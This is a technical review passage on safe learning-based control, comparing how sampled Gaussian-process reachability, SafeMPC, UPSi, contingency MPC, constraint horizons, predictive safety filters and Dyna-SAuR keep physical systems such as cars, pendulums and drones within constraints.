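In the 2024 experiments, the controller used 20 functions. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the simulated set approaches the true one as the number of functions goes to infinity, but they give no guarantee for 20. If the true g were one more draw from the same GP, then for any fixed plan, the true value of a given state variable at a given step would lie outside the range of the 20 simulations with probability 2/21, or about 10%. The chance of this happening at least once along the plan would be higher. A controller that pushes its plan up to the constraints in all 20 simulations would have little margin for such an error.

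### How many functions are enough?

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* supplies the missing guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the N sampled functions lies within ε of the true g at every state and input, provided that

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − exp(−(C_D + φ(ε))))

φ(ε) is the *small ball exponent*. A function drawn from the GP prior stays within ε of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ε)), so φ rises as ε shrinks. C_D is an upper bound on half the squared distance between g and the GP's mean, in a norm that heavily weights differences at the data points. The theorem requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of g, as SafeMPC's 2018 theorem does, but g need not be a random draw from the GP.

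Each sampled function is within ε of g with probability at least p = exp(−(C_D + φ(ε))), so the probability that none of the N functions is within ε of g is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The formula sets N large enough to keep this bound at or below δ/2. The other half of δ covers the possibility that C_D is too small.

At δ = 0.05, the number of functions depends on the exponent C_D + φ(ε) as follows:

| Exponent | Functions needed |
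|---|---|
| 3 | 73 |
| 5 | 546 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |
| 15 | about 12 million |
| 20 | about 1.8 billion |

A higher confidence costs little by comparison. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles N.

If several components of the dynamics are unknown, their exponents add, because a single sampled function has to be close in all of them at once. With an exponent of 3 each, four unknown components would require about 600,000 sampled functions, compared with 73 for one component.

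Measurement noise can make the bound useless. One term in C_D is β²/2 times the effective number of independent measurements. For ten widely spaced measurements and β = 2, that term alone is close to 20, which already means 1.8 billion functions. The experiments avoid this problem by using almost noise-free data and a version of C_D that assumes a known limit on the noise. For the pendulum, this gave only 70 functions at 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4.

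That figure is an estimate. It comes from counting how many draws from the GP stayed within ε of its mean, rather than from calculating φ(ε). The bound is also stricter than a controller needs, because it requires one function that is close to g everywhere, while a plan visits only a small part of the state space. Fewer functions might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover that case.

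### The part of the set that still grows

The best sampled function can still differ from g by ε, and this difference accumulates. The method therefore puts a ball around every simulated state. If the true dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L in one step, and fresh noise adds at most w, the radius of the ball after k steps is

(ε + w)·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

This is the same geometric growth as in the ellipsoid recursion, but it starts from a much smaller error. With L = 1.2 and no noise, a ball may grow to 0.12 after this many steps:

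| ε | Steps before the radius exceeds 0.12 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.002 | 14 |
| 0.0002 | 26 |

(The simulated states also spread out, so the plan would have to be somewhat shorter than this.)

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 12 steps, but the number of functions rises steeply. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, φ(ε) grows at most like (log 1/ε)^(1+d), where d is the number of inputs to the GP. When L is above one, ε has to shrink geometrically with T to keep the last ball the same size, so log 1/ε grows in proportion to T. A pendulum with two state variables and a torque has d = 3, so φ could grow with the fourth power of T. Doubling T might then raise φ from 3 to 48, giving more functions than any computer could simulate.

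When L is one or less, the problem mostly disappears. The experiments use feedback to bring L near or below one, with a feedback gain and a weighted measure of distance chosen together in advance so that neighbouring states separate as slowly as possible. For the car, L was 1.0016, and the ball after 51 steps is only about 53 times as large as after one. For the pendulum, L was 0.96, which limits the ball to 25 times its first size however long the plan is. Sampling therefore works over long horizons partly because feedback removes most of the growth.

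### Removing functions that no longer fit

Sampling makes it harder to prove recursive feasibility. Suppose one sampled function predicted that the car would drift left, but the car went straight. From the new position, the same function may predict that the rest of the old plan ends outside the safe set. The old plan then fails the check because of a function that has already made a wrong prediction.

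*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* discards such functions. After each step, the controller simulates the remaining inputs again from the state it actually reached. It compares each function's new path with the one it predicted a step earlier, and removes the function if the two differ by more than a limit cᵢ at any future step i. A function within ε of g can never exceed these limits, so it always stays. The constraints include a margin that covers the permitted shifts, so for the functions that remain, the old plan plus one terminal input still passes the check.

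This margin can be much larger than the ball. For L = 1 and no noise, the limits are cᵢ = (1 + 2i)ε, and the margin after i steps is their sum, i²ε. With ε = 0.002, the ball has a radius of 0.03 after 15 steps, but the margin is 0.45. If every sampled function also has a known limit on how much it stretches distances, a simpler formula applies, and the margin falls to 0.03 when that limit is also one. Without such a limit, ensuring recursive feasibility may reduce the usable space more than the remaining model error does.

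The proof also requires the controller to draw all its functions before it starts and only remove functions afterwards. An agent that retrained its GP during operation, as SafeMPC does, would have to draw new functions, and its old plan might be unsafe for one of them. The agent would then need a stored plan like SafeMPC's.

### Comparisons with SafeMPC's ellipsoids

In the 2024 pendulum test, Prajapat and colleagues predicted 31 steps of 15 milliseconds, or just under half a second. They used 45 data points and β = 2.5, and took the spread of 200,000 sampled functions as the true set. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially and became far larger than this set. A method that linearises the model and treats successive errors as independent gave ellipsoids that were far too small. The simulations with 20 functions came close to the true set.

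*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) tested a car making an emergency lane change over 51 steps, or about three seconds. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were extremely large after 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and soon became too large to compute. The sampled sets covered the whole manoeuvre. They became tighter as the number of sampled functions rose from 200 to 20,000 and then to 20 million, and with enough functions they stayed within the track.

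Both papers plot the sets without giving their sizes, so we can say only that the difference is large. Feedback may explain part of the difference. The pendulum test compared the methods on a fixed list of inputs, and Koller and colleagues had warned that sets predicted without feedback quickly become unreasonable. In the car test, the paper describes a feedback gain for the sampled sets but not for the ellipsoids. A fairer test would give both methods the same well-chosen gain.

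The comparisons also cover only the predicted sets. They do not test whether a safety plan longer than SafeMPC's four steps lets the agent explore more or earn more reward.

Computing time limits the number of functions a planner can use. In a 2024 driving simulation, a car overtook other vehicles while planning 16 steps ahead. The average times per planning problem, in milliseconds, were:

| Functions | One solver iteration | Two solver iterations |
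|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 43 |
| 20 | 32 | 64 |
| 40 | 51 | 100 |
| 80 | 111 | 235 |

One iteration with 20 functions fits easily within the car's 60-millisecond time step, but the driving simulation used two iterations, which together took slightly longer than the step. The 2025 pendulum controller used 70 functions and needed about 105 milliseconds per iteration, while its time step was 15 milliseconds, so it was seven times too slow to run in real time. Both tests used a server processor and a powerful graphics card. The car test used 20 million functions only to check one given input sequence, and planning with that many is infeasible.

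### Choosing the feedback and the inputs together

SafeMPC and the sampling method both fix their feedback gains in advance. A planner that chose a separate gain for each step could use strong feedback where the plan leaves control input unused and no feedback where it needs full braking.

Suppose a system multiplies deviations by 1.1 and adds a new error of at most 0.02 at each step, and the input has to stay between −1 and 1. (This leaves out the other error terms.) An emergency plan needs the full input for two steps and half of it in the third. The first input needs no correction, because the present state is known. The choice is between these gains:

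| Gain at step 2 | Gain at step 3 | Radius after step 3 | Largest planned input at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.066 | 1 |
| −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.020 | 0.978 |
| 0 | −1.1 | 0.020 | 1 |

Only the last choice gives both full braking and a small final set. The same gain at both steps cannot do this.

Koller and colleagues found it difficult to optimise the gains, and the algebra suggests a reason. If K₂ and K₃ are the gains and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the errors of the three steps, the final deviation is

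(1.1 + K₂)(1.1 + K₃)w₁ + (1.1 + K₃)w₂ + w₃

The gains multiply each other, and a longer plan has longer products. This makes the problem non-convex even for a linear system.

*System level synthesis*, a way of designing controllers, avoids these products by choosing directly how each input responds to each earlier error. The second input gets a correction M₂₁w₁, and the third gets M₃₁w₁ + M₃₂w₂. (The controller can work out each past error by comparing the state it reached with the one it predicted.) The final deviation becomes

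(1.1² + 1.1M₂₁ + M₃₁)w₁ + (1.1 + M₃₂)w₂ + w₃

which is linear in the unknown responses. For a linear system with errors of known maximum size, the planner can then choose the inputs and the feedback together in one convex problem.

SafeMPC would lose part of this advantage. Its error limits depend on where the plan goes and how large the sets are, and the sets depend on the responses, so the whole problem is non-convex again. For a cart and pole with T = 15, separate gains would also add 56 unknowns to the 15 planned inputs, and separate responses would add 420.

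No response term multiplies the error w₃, because the controller cannot correct an error before it happens. The last set is therefore at least as large as the set of possible errors from one step, however good the feedback is.

### Keeping the plan where the model is accurate

UPSi, the safety filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, allows only plans that stay where the model is accurate, and then leaves model error out of the growing uncertainty set.

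Its model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and the variance of the noise, and UPSi measures how far the predicted states disagree. For one state variable, UPSi calculates

G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the disagreement)

and requires G to be at least a threshold ξ along the whole plan. With several variables it uses an average. Within this region, the proof assumes that the combined model has negligible bias and doesn't underestimate the noise. The ellipsoids then have to cover only the noise and the linearisation error.

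Whether the bias is negligible depends on ξ. At ξ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the networks' predictions may be one third of the noise's, and at ξ = 0.7 about two thirds. Over several steps, a constant bias adds up, while noise partly cancels. If a system neither amplifies nor shrinks deviations, and the combined model is wrong in the same direction at every step by a third of the noise's standard deviation, the accumulated bias equals the standard deviation of the accumulated noise after nine steps. UPSi's plans were 9 to 15 steps long. For a system without noise, like the ones SafeMPC was designed for, G would be close to zero wherever the networks disagreed at all.

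In a cart-pole test, the full version of UPSi's ellipsoids contained the paths of 100,000 simulations. The test used known smoothness constants and a model trained on plenty of data, so it mainly confirms the geometry.

The learning experiments used a simpler version without the formal guarantee. It had no feedback, ignored the linearisation error, and added up variances as if successive errors were independent. It checked G only at the centre of each ellipsoid. The designers tuned the size of the ellipsoids for each task:

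| Task | T | Share of the predicted distribution inside each ellipsoid | Threshold ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Cart and pole | 15 | 95% | 0.7 |
| Drone | 9 | 40% | 0.9 |

The drone has 12 state variables, so under the model's own predictions the state would fall outside the ellipsoid more often than inside it. A nine-step horizon with such a set is weak evidence of how long a plan with a real guarantee could be.

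Even so, UPSi worked better than XMPSC, an earlier safety filter for network ensembles. Across eight training runs per task, agents with UPSi earned about as much reward as ordinary MBPO agents and broke the constraints less often than agents with XMPSC. The difference was greater for the cart and pole and the drone than for the pendulum. The paper suggests that XMPSC did worse because nothing stopped its plans from exploiting errors in the model. UPSi also found valid plans more often. These results are stronger evidence for the accuracy requirement than for the longer horizon, because the experiments did not vary T on its own.

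UPSi also enlarges the safe set during training. If a valid plan leads from a state into the safe set, that state is safe too, and the filter can add it. The simpler version collects such states, removes outliers, and fits a convex region around the rest. That region may include unchecked states, for example between two safe areas on either side of an obstacle. The original backup controller may also not work everywhere in the enlarged set. When the stored plan runs out, the simpler version applies the learning agent's action without checking it, so its fallback is much weaker than SafeMPC's.

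### What a longer plan demands of the data

More data shrink the sets, but the accuracy an agent needs also depends on how far it plans. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to learn the dynamics without resets and without ever violating the constraints. The agent looks for a plan that is safe for every dynamics function in its uncertainty set and that, for at least one of them, reaches a state where the model is uncertain. If the system follows the predicted path, the agent gets a measurement there. If it deviates, the prediction must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent learns from the error.

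The second case only works if a large deviation really implies a large model error. If the uncertainty is at most ε_c everywhere along the path and the noise at most w, the real path can differ from the planned one after T steps by no more than (ε_c + w)·(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹). The agent must therefore aim for states where the uncertainty is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + w)·(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

where L_w limits how quickly the uncertainty changes with distance. Exploration stops when no safe plan reaches such a state, so ε_d is the uncertainty that may remain at the end.

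Suppose L = 1.1, L_w = 0.5, there is no noise, and the target is ε_d = 0.1. The agent then has to collect data until ε_c falls to about 0.011 for T = 10, 0.0034 for T = 20, and 0.00045 for T = 40. The limit on the number of exploration rounds contains the factor 1/ε_c², which is 11 times larger for T = 20 than for T = 10, and over 600 times larger for T = 40.

Noise limits the safety horizon regardless of how much data is collected. With w = 0.001, the noise term alone exceeds 0.1 once T is above 31, so no amount of exploration would reach the target. A feedback policy that reduces L to one or below would make both problems much milder.

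The agent also keeps only the functions that fit inside every confidence band it has computed so far. New data can then only remove functions, so a plan that was safe for all of them stays safe after the update. SafeMPC's sets lack this property, because a new GP mean can move the band.

Prajapat and colleagues compared exploration strategies in simulated car racing and drone flight. A version of the agent that explored only where this could improve its reward had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of agents that explored first or not at all. Computing one input sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds. The tests did not compare horizons, so the evidence for the horizon's effect is theoretical.

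### How much of the growth is avoidable

The earlier one-dimensional example gives an idea of how much an exact set could gain. Suppose that h is a straight line with slope 1.1 and that g may lie anywhere within 0.02 of its predicted value. The worst fixed function is then wrong by 0.02 in the same direction everywhere, as if the cart's rail sloped slightly. Its error adds up in full:

| Step | SafeMPC, no feedback | Exact set, no feedback | SafeMPC, K = −0.6 | Exact set, K = −0.6 |
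|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Without feedback, even the exact set is slightly too large at step 5 for a safe set of half-width 0.12, so the controller still can't plan more than four steps ahead. With feedback, both methods allow planning over any horizon. In this example, most of the growth comes from the system's instability, so a better description of the uncertainty cannot remove it.

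The cart with the unknown motor is the opposite case, since all of its predicted uncertainty after two steps came from the calculation. Real systems probably lie between the two. The slack should matter more for a car or a drone than for the systems in this table, because enclosing errors in ellipsoids wastes more space when there are more variables. Sampling can remove most of that slack if the system needs few enough functions. Limiting the real growth of a persistent error requires feedback, which still leaves at least one step's error in the last set. Data can reduce the part of that error that comes from the model, but not the part from noise.

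## How do other methods separate safety from long-term performance?

SafeMPC computes a short safety plan and a long performance plan in one optimisation problem, but other methods separate safety from performance differently. Contingency MPC plans simultaneously for normal conditions and for one particular emergency, such as ice on the road. A predictive safety filter lets any policy pursue the task and checks each action before the system carries it out. Another design computes a single plan but applies the constraints only to the first part. Dyna-SAuR (2026) learns a policy and a filter, each with its own discount factor.

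| Design | Safety part | Performance part | Link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC | Plan that ends in the safe set for every possible state | Plan with the lowest expected cost | Same first inputs | Constraints hold for the whole run with a chosen probability |
| Contingency MPC, one car | Plan for one known emergency | Plan for normal driving | Same first input | None in the road tests, which used soft limits |
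| Contingency MPC, many vehicles | Plan to stop inside a reserved region | Plan towards the destination | Same first input | No collisions, if the models are exact |
| Predictive safety filter | Plan that ends in the safe set | Any policy | Smallest change to the proposed input | Constraints hold for the whole run with a chosen probability |
| MPC with a constraint horizon | First T steps of the plan | All H steps of the same plan | One shared plan | Constraints always hold, if the model is exact and the constraint set is suitable |
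| Dyna-SAuR | Learned filter | Learned policy | Nearest permitted action | None |

The experiments below show what a design gains over a simpler controller. None of them tests two of these designs on the same task, so the results can't be used to rank the designs.

### Planning for an emergency that may not happen

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) presents a controller that makes two plans from the current state. The *nominal plan* follows the road under normal conditions. The *contingency plan* assumes that a specific emergency has happened and must keep the car safe. Both plans must begin with the same input, as in SafeMPC with r = 1, so the car can apply that input without choosing between them.

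The two plans can use different models and different cost functions. In the 2019 experiment, the nominal plan assumed snow and the contingency plan assumed ice. The nominal plan was penalised for leaving the centre of the lane and for jerky steering. The contingency plan was penalised for its position and heading only at the end, and heavily penalised for leaving the road or becoming unstable. It had no penalty for jerky steering, presumably because passengers would accept some discomfort to stay on the road.

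Alsterda and colleagues tested the controller on an automated Volkswagen GTI in a left-hand turn at 5 metres per second. They used a friction coefficient μ of 0.25 for snow and 0.10 for ice. The tightest turn a car can make without sliding has a radius of v²/(μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At this speed, that is about 10 metres on snow and 25 metres on ice, so ice can make it impossible to take a turn that would be easy on snow.

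On the snow-covered turn, an ordinary MPC controller stayed close to the centre of the lane. Contingency MPC moved to the outside before the turn and steered in early, which made the turn gentler. There turned out to be no ice, so the detour was unnecessary.

On polished ice, the ordinary controller lost control of the car, which slid past the edge of the road and recovered only when it reached snow on the far side. With contingency MPC, the car took the same wide approach as before and drifted 20 centimetres past the edge. According to Alsterda and colleagues, the ordinary controller could not have ensured safety after reaching the ice, so the benefit came from the approach.

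The car, speed and turn were the same in both runs, but only one controller accounted for possible ice. The experiment therefore shows that preparing for the right emergency helps, but not that two plans work better than one cautious plan that also allows for ice.

It also does not demonstrate a safety guarantee. The controller treated the road edges and the stability limits as soft constraints, and the car violated both. One cause was the tyre model, which approximated a curve with straight lines. This approximation quickly becomes inaccurate on ice, so some plans relied on more grip than the tyres had. Slowing down might have been the simplest solution, but the controller could only steer because a separate system set the speed in advance.

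### How much to sacrifice for an unlikely emergency

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) compares contingency MPC with a single cautious plan. The contingency controller minimises a weighted sum of the costs of two plans, a contingency plan with weight P_c, between 0 and 1, and a nominal plan with weight 1 − P_c.

Their first test was a simple simulation. A point moves forward one unit per step towards a barrier ten steps away. The barrier is out of the way at first but may start to rise at any time. The point can move sideways by any amount, at a cost equal to the square of each movement. If it has to end up a distance y to the side after N steps, the cautious plan spreads the movement evenly and starts with y/N. Contingency MPC starts with

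y·P_c/(P_c + N − 1)

because the nominal plan has no reason to move sideways except for the first input that the two plans share. With y = 1 and N = 10, this gives:

| P_c | First sideways movement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

At P_c = 1, the controller behaves exactly like the cautious one. At P_c = 0, it doesn't move aside until the barrier starts to rise, but it still checks at every step that it could move aside.

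When the barrier had a 10% chance of starting to rise at each step, a P_c of about 0.25 gave the lowest average cost. That is well below the probability of the emergency, which was a 65% chance that the barrier would start to rise within ten steps. The two differ partly because a barrier that starts late is still too low to matter when the point arrives.

This simulation compares only cost. It can't show whether the contingency plan is needed for safety, because sideways movement has no limit and even a controller that ignored the barrier until the last step could jump clear of it.

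The road test limited how fast the car could react. A two-tonne automated car drove at 12 metres per second down a narrow lane past parked cars, and a door on one of them might open. The door could extend one metre into the lane and open at 2 metres per second, so it would be fully open after half a second, in which time the car would travel six metres.

With P_c = 0.25, the car had moved about 11 centimetres away from the parked cars by the time the door began to open, and it then steered around the door. Alsterda and Gerdes repeated the test with other values of P_c, opening the door at the same moment each time. With P_c = 0, the car stayed on its line until the door moved, then had to corner harder than in any other run and reached the limit on how fast the steering could turn. With P_c = 1, it made the full detour of a cautious controller.

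Because only the weight changed, the comparison shows that a small early movement can make an emergency manoeuvre much gentler. But the car had no sensors for detecting the hazard. It was given the door's position and maximum opening speed in advance, whereas a real car would first have to identify which doors posed a risk.

SafeMPC's safety plan has to work for every state that is possible under its model, whereas a plan in Contingency MPC covers one named event and does not protect against emergencies that nobody has specified. This narrower coverage lets the controller avoid the growing sets of possible states that limit SafeMPC's safety horizon.

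### A shorter emergency plan for each of many vehicles

In both road tests, the emergency plan was as long as the normal one, with 50 steps each on the icy turn and 20 each beside the parked cars. On the icy turn, adding the emergency plan raised the average solving time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds.

Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, chose the two lengths separately. In their simulations, vehicles had to avoid one another without communicating. The emergency plan only had to bring a vehicle to a stop, so its length followed from the braking time:

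1 + v_max/(a_max·Δt), with the fraction rounded up

Here v_max is the top speed, a_max is the strongest braking and Δt is the length of a step. The extra step covers the input that the emergency plan shares with the normal plan.

| Controller | Emergency plan | Normal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Icy turn (2019) | 12.2 s | 12.2 s |
| Car door (2021) | 3.85 s | 3.85 s |
| Many vehicles (May 2026) | at least 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
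| Many vehicles (August 2026) | 1.8 s | 2.0 s |

The last row comes from *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing*, in which the same two researchers improved the method. The normal plan there was only one step longer than the emergency plan. The two plans in these controllers differ more in purpose than in length, so the controllers provide little evidence about combining a very short safety plan with a very long performance plan.

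The method's main contribution is a guarantee against collisions. Each vehicle reserves a disc around itself large enough to stop in. If no two discs overlap and every vehicle stays inside its own, no vehicles can collide. Every vehicle has the rule for calculating the discs, so it can work out its neighbours' discs from what it observes.

In the August simulation, for example, a vehicle at its top speed of 3 metres per second needed a disc with a radius of 3.25 metres. This radius included 0.4 metres for the vehicle's body, 0.6 metres for the shared first step, and 2.25 metres for braking at 2 metres per second squared.

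The discs move with the vehicles, so they could overlap. In the May version, a vehicle whose new disc would cause a conflict temporarily keeps its old one, which still contains its emergency plan. Every vehicle therefore has to store which discs the others were using one step earlier. This is awkward when vehicles come and go or when sensors have a limited range.

The August version instead draws a line midway between two discs while they are still apart. If the discs later overlap, each vehicle may use only the part of its disc on its own side of the line. The sensors must reach at least twice the radius of the largest disc, or 6.5 metres here, so that two vehicles detect each other before their discs can overlap.

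Both versions are recursively feasible, unlike SafeMPC. The standard proof works because the model is exact, so the vehicle arrives exactly where predicted, and because the input added at the end of the old plan only has to keep the vehicle stationary.

In the August simulation, 50 vehicles crossed a four-way junction without knowing one another's routes. Their centres stayed at least 1.026 metres apart, and the vehicles would have touched at 0.8 metres. The May simulations, with 5, 10 and 20 vehicles, also had no collisions.

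The simulated vehicles matched their models, so these results do not test how the guarantee holds up under model error, its weakest point. If the brakes slowed a vehicle at 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2, it would need 2.5 metres to stop from top speed. It could end up 25 centimetres outside its disc, in space that another vehicle might already have reserved.

The proofs also do not guarantee that every vehicle reaches its destination. They show that each vehicle settles towards a safe stopping state. The controller tries to place this state near the destination, but it could be elsewhere if other vehicles block the way.

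### Applying the constraints to part of one plan

*Constraint Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (Do Nascimento, Wang et al., 2025) uses a single plan of H steps. The input limits apply throughout the plan, but the state constraints apply only to the first T steps, called the *constraint horizon*. The controller can then estimate costs far ahead without requiring the distant part of the plan to be safe.

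The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, and the controller knows them exactly.
- The constraint set is *control invariant*, which means that from every state in it, some permitted input leads to another state in it.
- The system starts inside the set.

Under these conditions, the controller always has a valid plan, even at T = 1, because there is always an input that keeps the system in the set for another step.

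Such a set is difficult to find. For the car approaching the parked lorry, the set must exclude every state from which the car can no longer stop in time, so the designer must work out the consequences of braking before the controller starts planning.

SafeMPC can work with a smaller safe set because the system may leave the set as long as it has a plan for returning. In the method discussed here, the system must stay inside the set at every step, so a small set would severely limit what it can do.

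Do Nascimento and colleagues also bound the cost that the system actually pays over an endless run. This cost is at most 1/α times the cost that the controller predicted for its H-step plan, where

α = 1 − β^(T+1)/(β + 1)^(T−1)

The bound applies only when α is above zero. The number β describes how quickly costs fall. Roughly, a plan may cost at most β + 1 times as much as its first step, so β is small when the system approaches its target quickly. (A further condition limits how much the cost rises when one constrained step is added to the unconstrained part.) The formula gives the following values of 1/α:

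| β | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | no bound | no bound | 4.6 |

Although T = 1 is enough for safety, a longer T gives a better guarantee about cost. H does not appear in the formula for α. Do Nascimento and colleagues say that a longer prediction horizon also tightens the bound, but they keep the number of unconstrained steps fixed when they lengthen the plan, so T grows too. Adding only unconstrained steps would not increase α and could reduce it, since a longer plan may have a higher total cost relative to the cost of its first step and so need a larger β.

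If the controller could get stuck away from its target, no β would satisfy the bound with a positive α, because a stuck controller would incur a cost at every step and its total cost would be infinite. The method of do Nascimento and colleagues computes β during operation, but the theorem requires it to hold for every state in the constraint set. A value that works along one path therefore doesn't prove that the controller would reach its target from elsewhere.

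### Checking the actions of any policy

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, remove the performance plan from the optimisation altogether. A policy, which may be a neural network or a human driver, proposes an input u_L. The filter then looks for a backup plan of T steps whose first input u₀ is as close as possible to the proposal:

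minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to four requirements:

- The plan starts at the current state and follows the model.
- Every state and input obeys the constraints.
- The plan stays where the model is reliable.
- The last state lies in the safe set.

If some valid plan begins with u_L, the distance is zero and the proposal passes unchanged. The objective doesn't include the task, and the later inputs of the backup plan can be any that bring the system back to safety. The policy does all the long-term planning, and it may have learned from rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

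For example, suppose a car is travelling at 19.4 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The backup plan has 40 steps of 0.1 seconds and must end with the car stationary. The last 39 steps can remove 19.5 m/s, so the car can't be going faster than that after the first step. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the car would reach 19.6 m/s, so the filter reduces the acceleration to 1 m/s². It would leave a proposal of 0.5 m/s² unchanged.

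The filter searches only for a backup plan from the present state, which makes it practical for larger systems than methods that compute the whole set of safe states in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrate the filter in simulation on a pendulum and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four inputs. The drawback is that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

When the filter finds no plan of the full T steps, it searches for a shorter one. It searches for a plan of T − 1 steps one time step after its last success, T − 2 steps after two, and so on, until the backup controller takes over. If the model is exact, the rest of the last successful plan always solves the shorter problem.

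In this fallback, the filter still chooses the safe input closest to the policy's proposal, so it may interrupt the task less than SafeMPC's fallback, which applies the next input of the stored plan regardless of the task. But SafeMPC's fallback needs no further search, so it is more dependable if the solver fails, for example by running out of time.

Wabersich and Zeilinger model the unknown part of the dynamics with fixed parameters whose values are known only as a probability distribution. The filter plans one path using a single estimate of the parameters and keeps it a margin away from the constraints. It also keeps the path out of regions where the model is too uncertain, as UPSi later did with neural networks. The resulting problem is about as hard to solve as ordinary MPC. As in SafeMPC, the designer sets a single safety probability for the whole run.

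### A filter with its own discount factor

The filter above needs a safe set and an optimisation at every step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a learned filter. The method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data.

The filter is a neural network that divides the available actions in two. In every state it chooses a direction w and a threshold b, and permits the actions a for which

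w·a ≥ b

If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. For a cart with one motor whose input runs from −1 to 1, the filter might permit only inputs of at least 0.8, which forces the cart to accelerate hard to one side.

The filter learns through its own reinforcement learning problem, separate from the task. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays safe and in a region where the dynamics model is reliable. If it leaves that region or the system fails, the attempt ends with a reward of −1/(1 − γ_s), where γ_s is the filter's own discount factor. A failure after k safe steps then gives a total of

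(1 − 2γ_sᵏ)/(1 − γ_s)

and never failing gives 1/(1 − γ_s).

One can interpret the discount γ_s as a random time limit, where the attempt stops with probability 1 − γ_s at each step. The expected length, 1/(1 − γ_s) steps, replaces T. The policy uses a different discount factor for the task, so the designer can give the filter an expected horizon of 20 steps and the policy one of 100.

Unlike T, this horizon has no sharp end. The following table gives the filter's total reward as a share of the maximum:

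| Safe steps before failure | γ_s = 0.9 (10 steps expected) | γ_s = 0.95 (20 steps) | γ_s = 0.99 (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −18% | −55% | −90% |
| 20 | 76% | 28% | −64% |
| 50 | 99% | 85% | −21% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 27% |

With γ_s = 0.9, a filter that lets the system fail after 50 steps scores almost as well as one that prevents failure. The score also includes a small penalty for restricting the policy, without which the filter could forbid nearly everything. If a failure is far enough away, preventing it may raise the score by less than this penalty lowers it. The designer therefore has to choose γ_s so that the expected horizon is comfortably longer than the delay between a mistake and the failure it causes.

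A separate discount also avoids a problem with Thomas and colleagues' penalty, which had to outweigh the task rewards an agent could collect before a violation. Dyna-SAuR's filter does not use the task rewards, so a faster lap cannot compensate for a crash.

### Learning in a model before acting

Dyna-SAuR trains the filter only in a learned model, an ensemble of neural networks, where failures do no damage. Once the filter passes a test in the model, the policy starts learning in the real environment with the filter active. The new data improve the model and enlarge the region where it is reliable, so the next filter can permit more.

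Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart and pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six inputs. They ran training ten times for each method. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the other methods. On the cart and pole, no Dyna-SAuR run failed more than once.

The comparison was fair in one respect, because the methods that couldn't use the initial data got the same number of practice steps before Eisele and colleagues started counting failures. But the other methods had no comparable way to learn about danger without experiencing it. PPO-Lagrangian only limits failures on average. DH-RL learns a filter by trial and error and was meant for a simulator, where failures are harmless. Infoprop-Dyna has no safety mechanism. The results show the value of learning a filter in a model, but not whether this filter is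 better than other model-based ones, such as UPSi.

Dyna-SAuR also does not guarantee safety. Its filter is safe in the real system only as far as the model is accurate where the ensemble appears certain. Because the noise is unbounded, Eisele and colleagues define safety over a finite time instead of forever. On the walker, the policy's performance stopped improving, which they connect to the reliable region being hard to enlarge when there are many state variables.

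### Can a policy learn to work with its filter?

Koller and colleagues object that a filter can trap a policy that keeps proposing the same forbidden action, as in their Example 10. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat the filter and the machine as one new system, so the policy can learn from the results of its corrected actions and stop proposing forbidden ones.

This approach has two difficulties. First, where the filter intervenes, many proposals lead to the same action. In the car example, proposals of 2 and 3 metres per second squared both become 1, so they earn the same reward, which gives the policy no information about which is closer to being acceptable. A penalty for being corrected, like the one Pfrommer and colleagues used, would provide that information. Second, because of the fallback, the same proposal in the same state may have a different result depending on how long ago the filter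 last found a full-length plan, which the policy does not normally observe.

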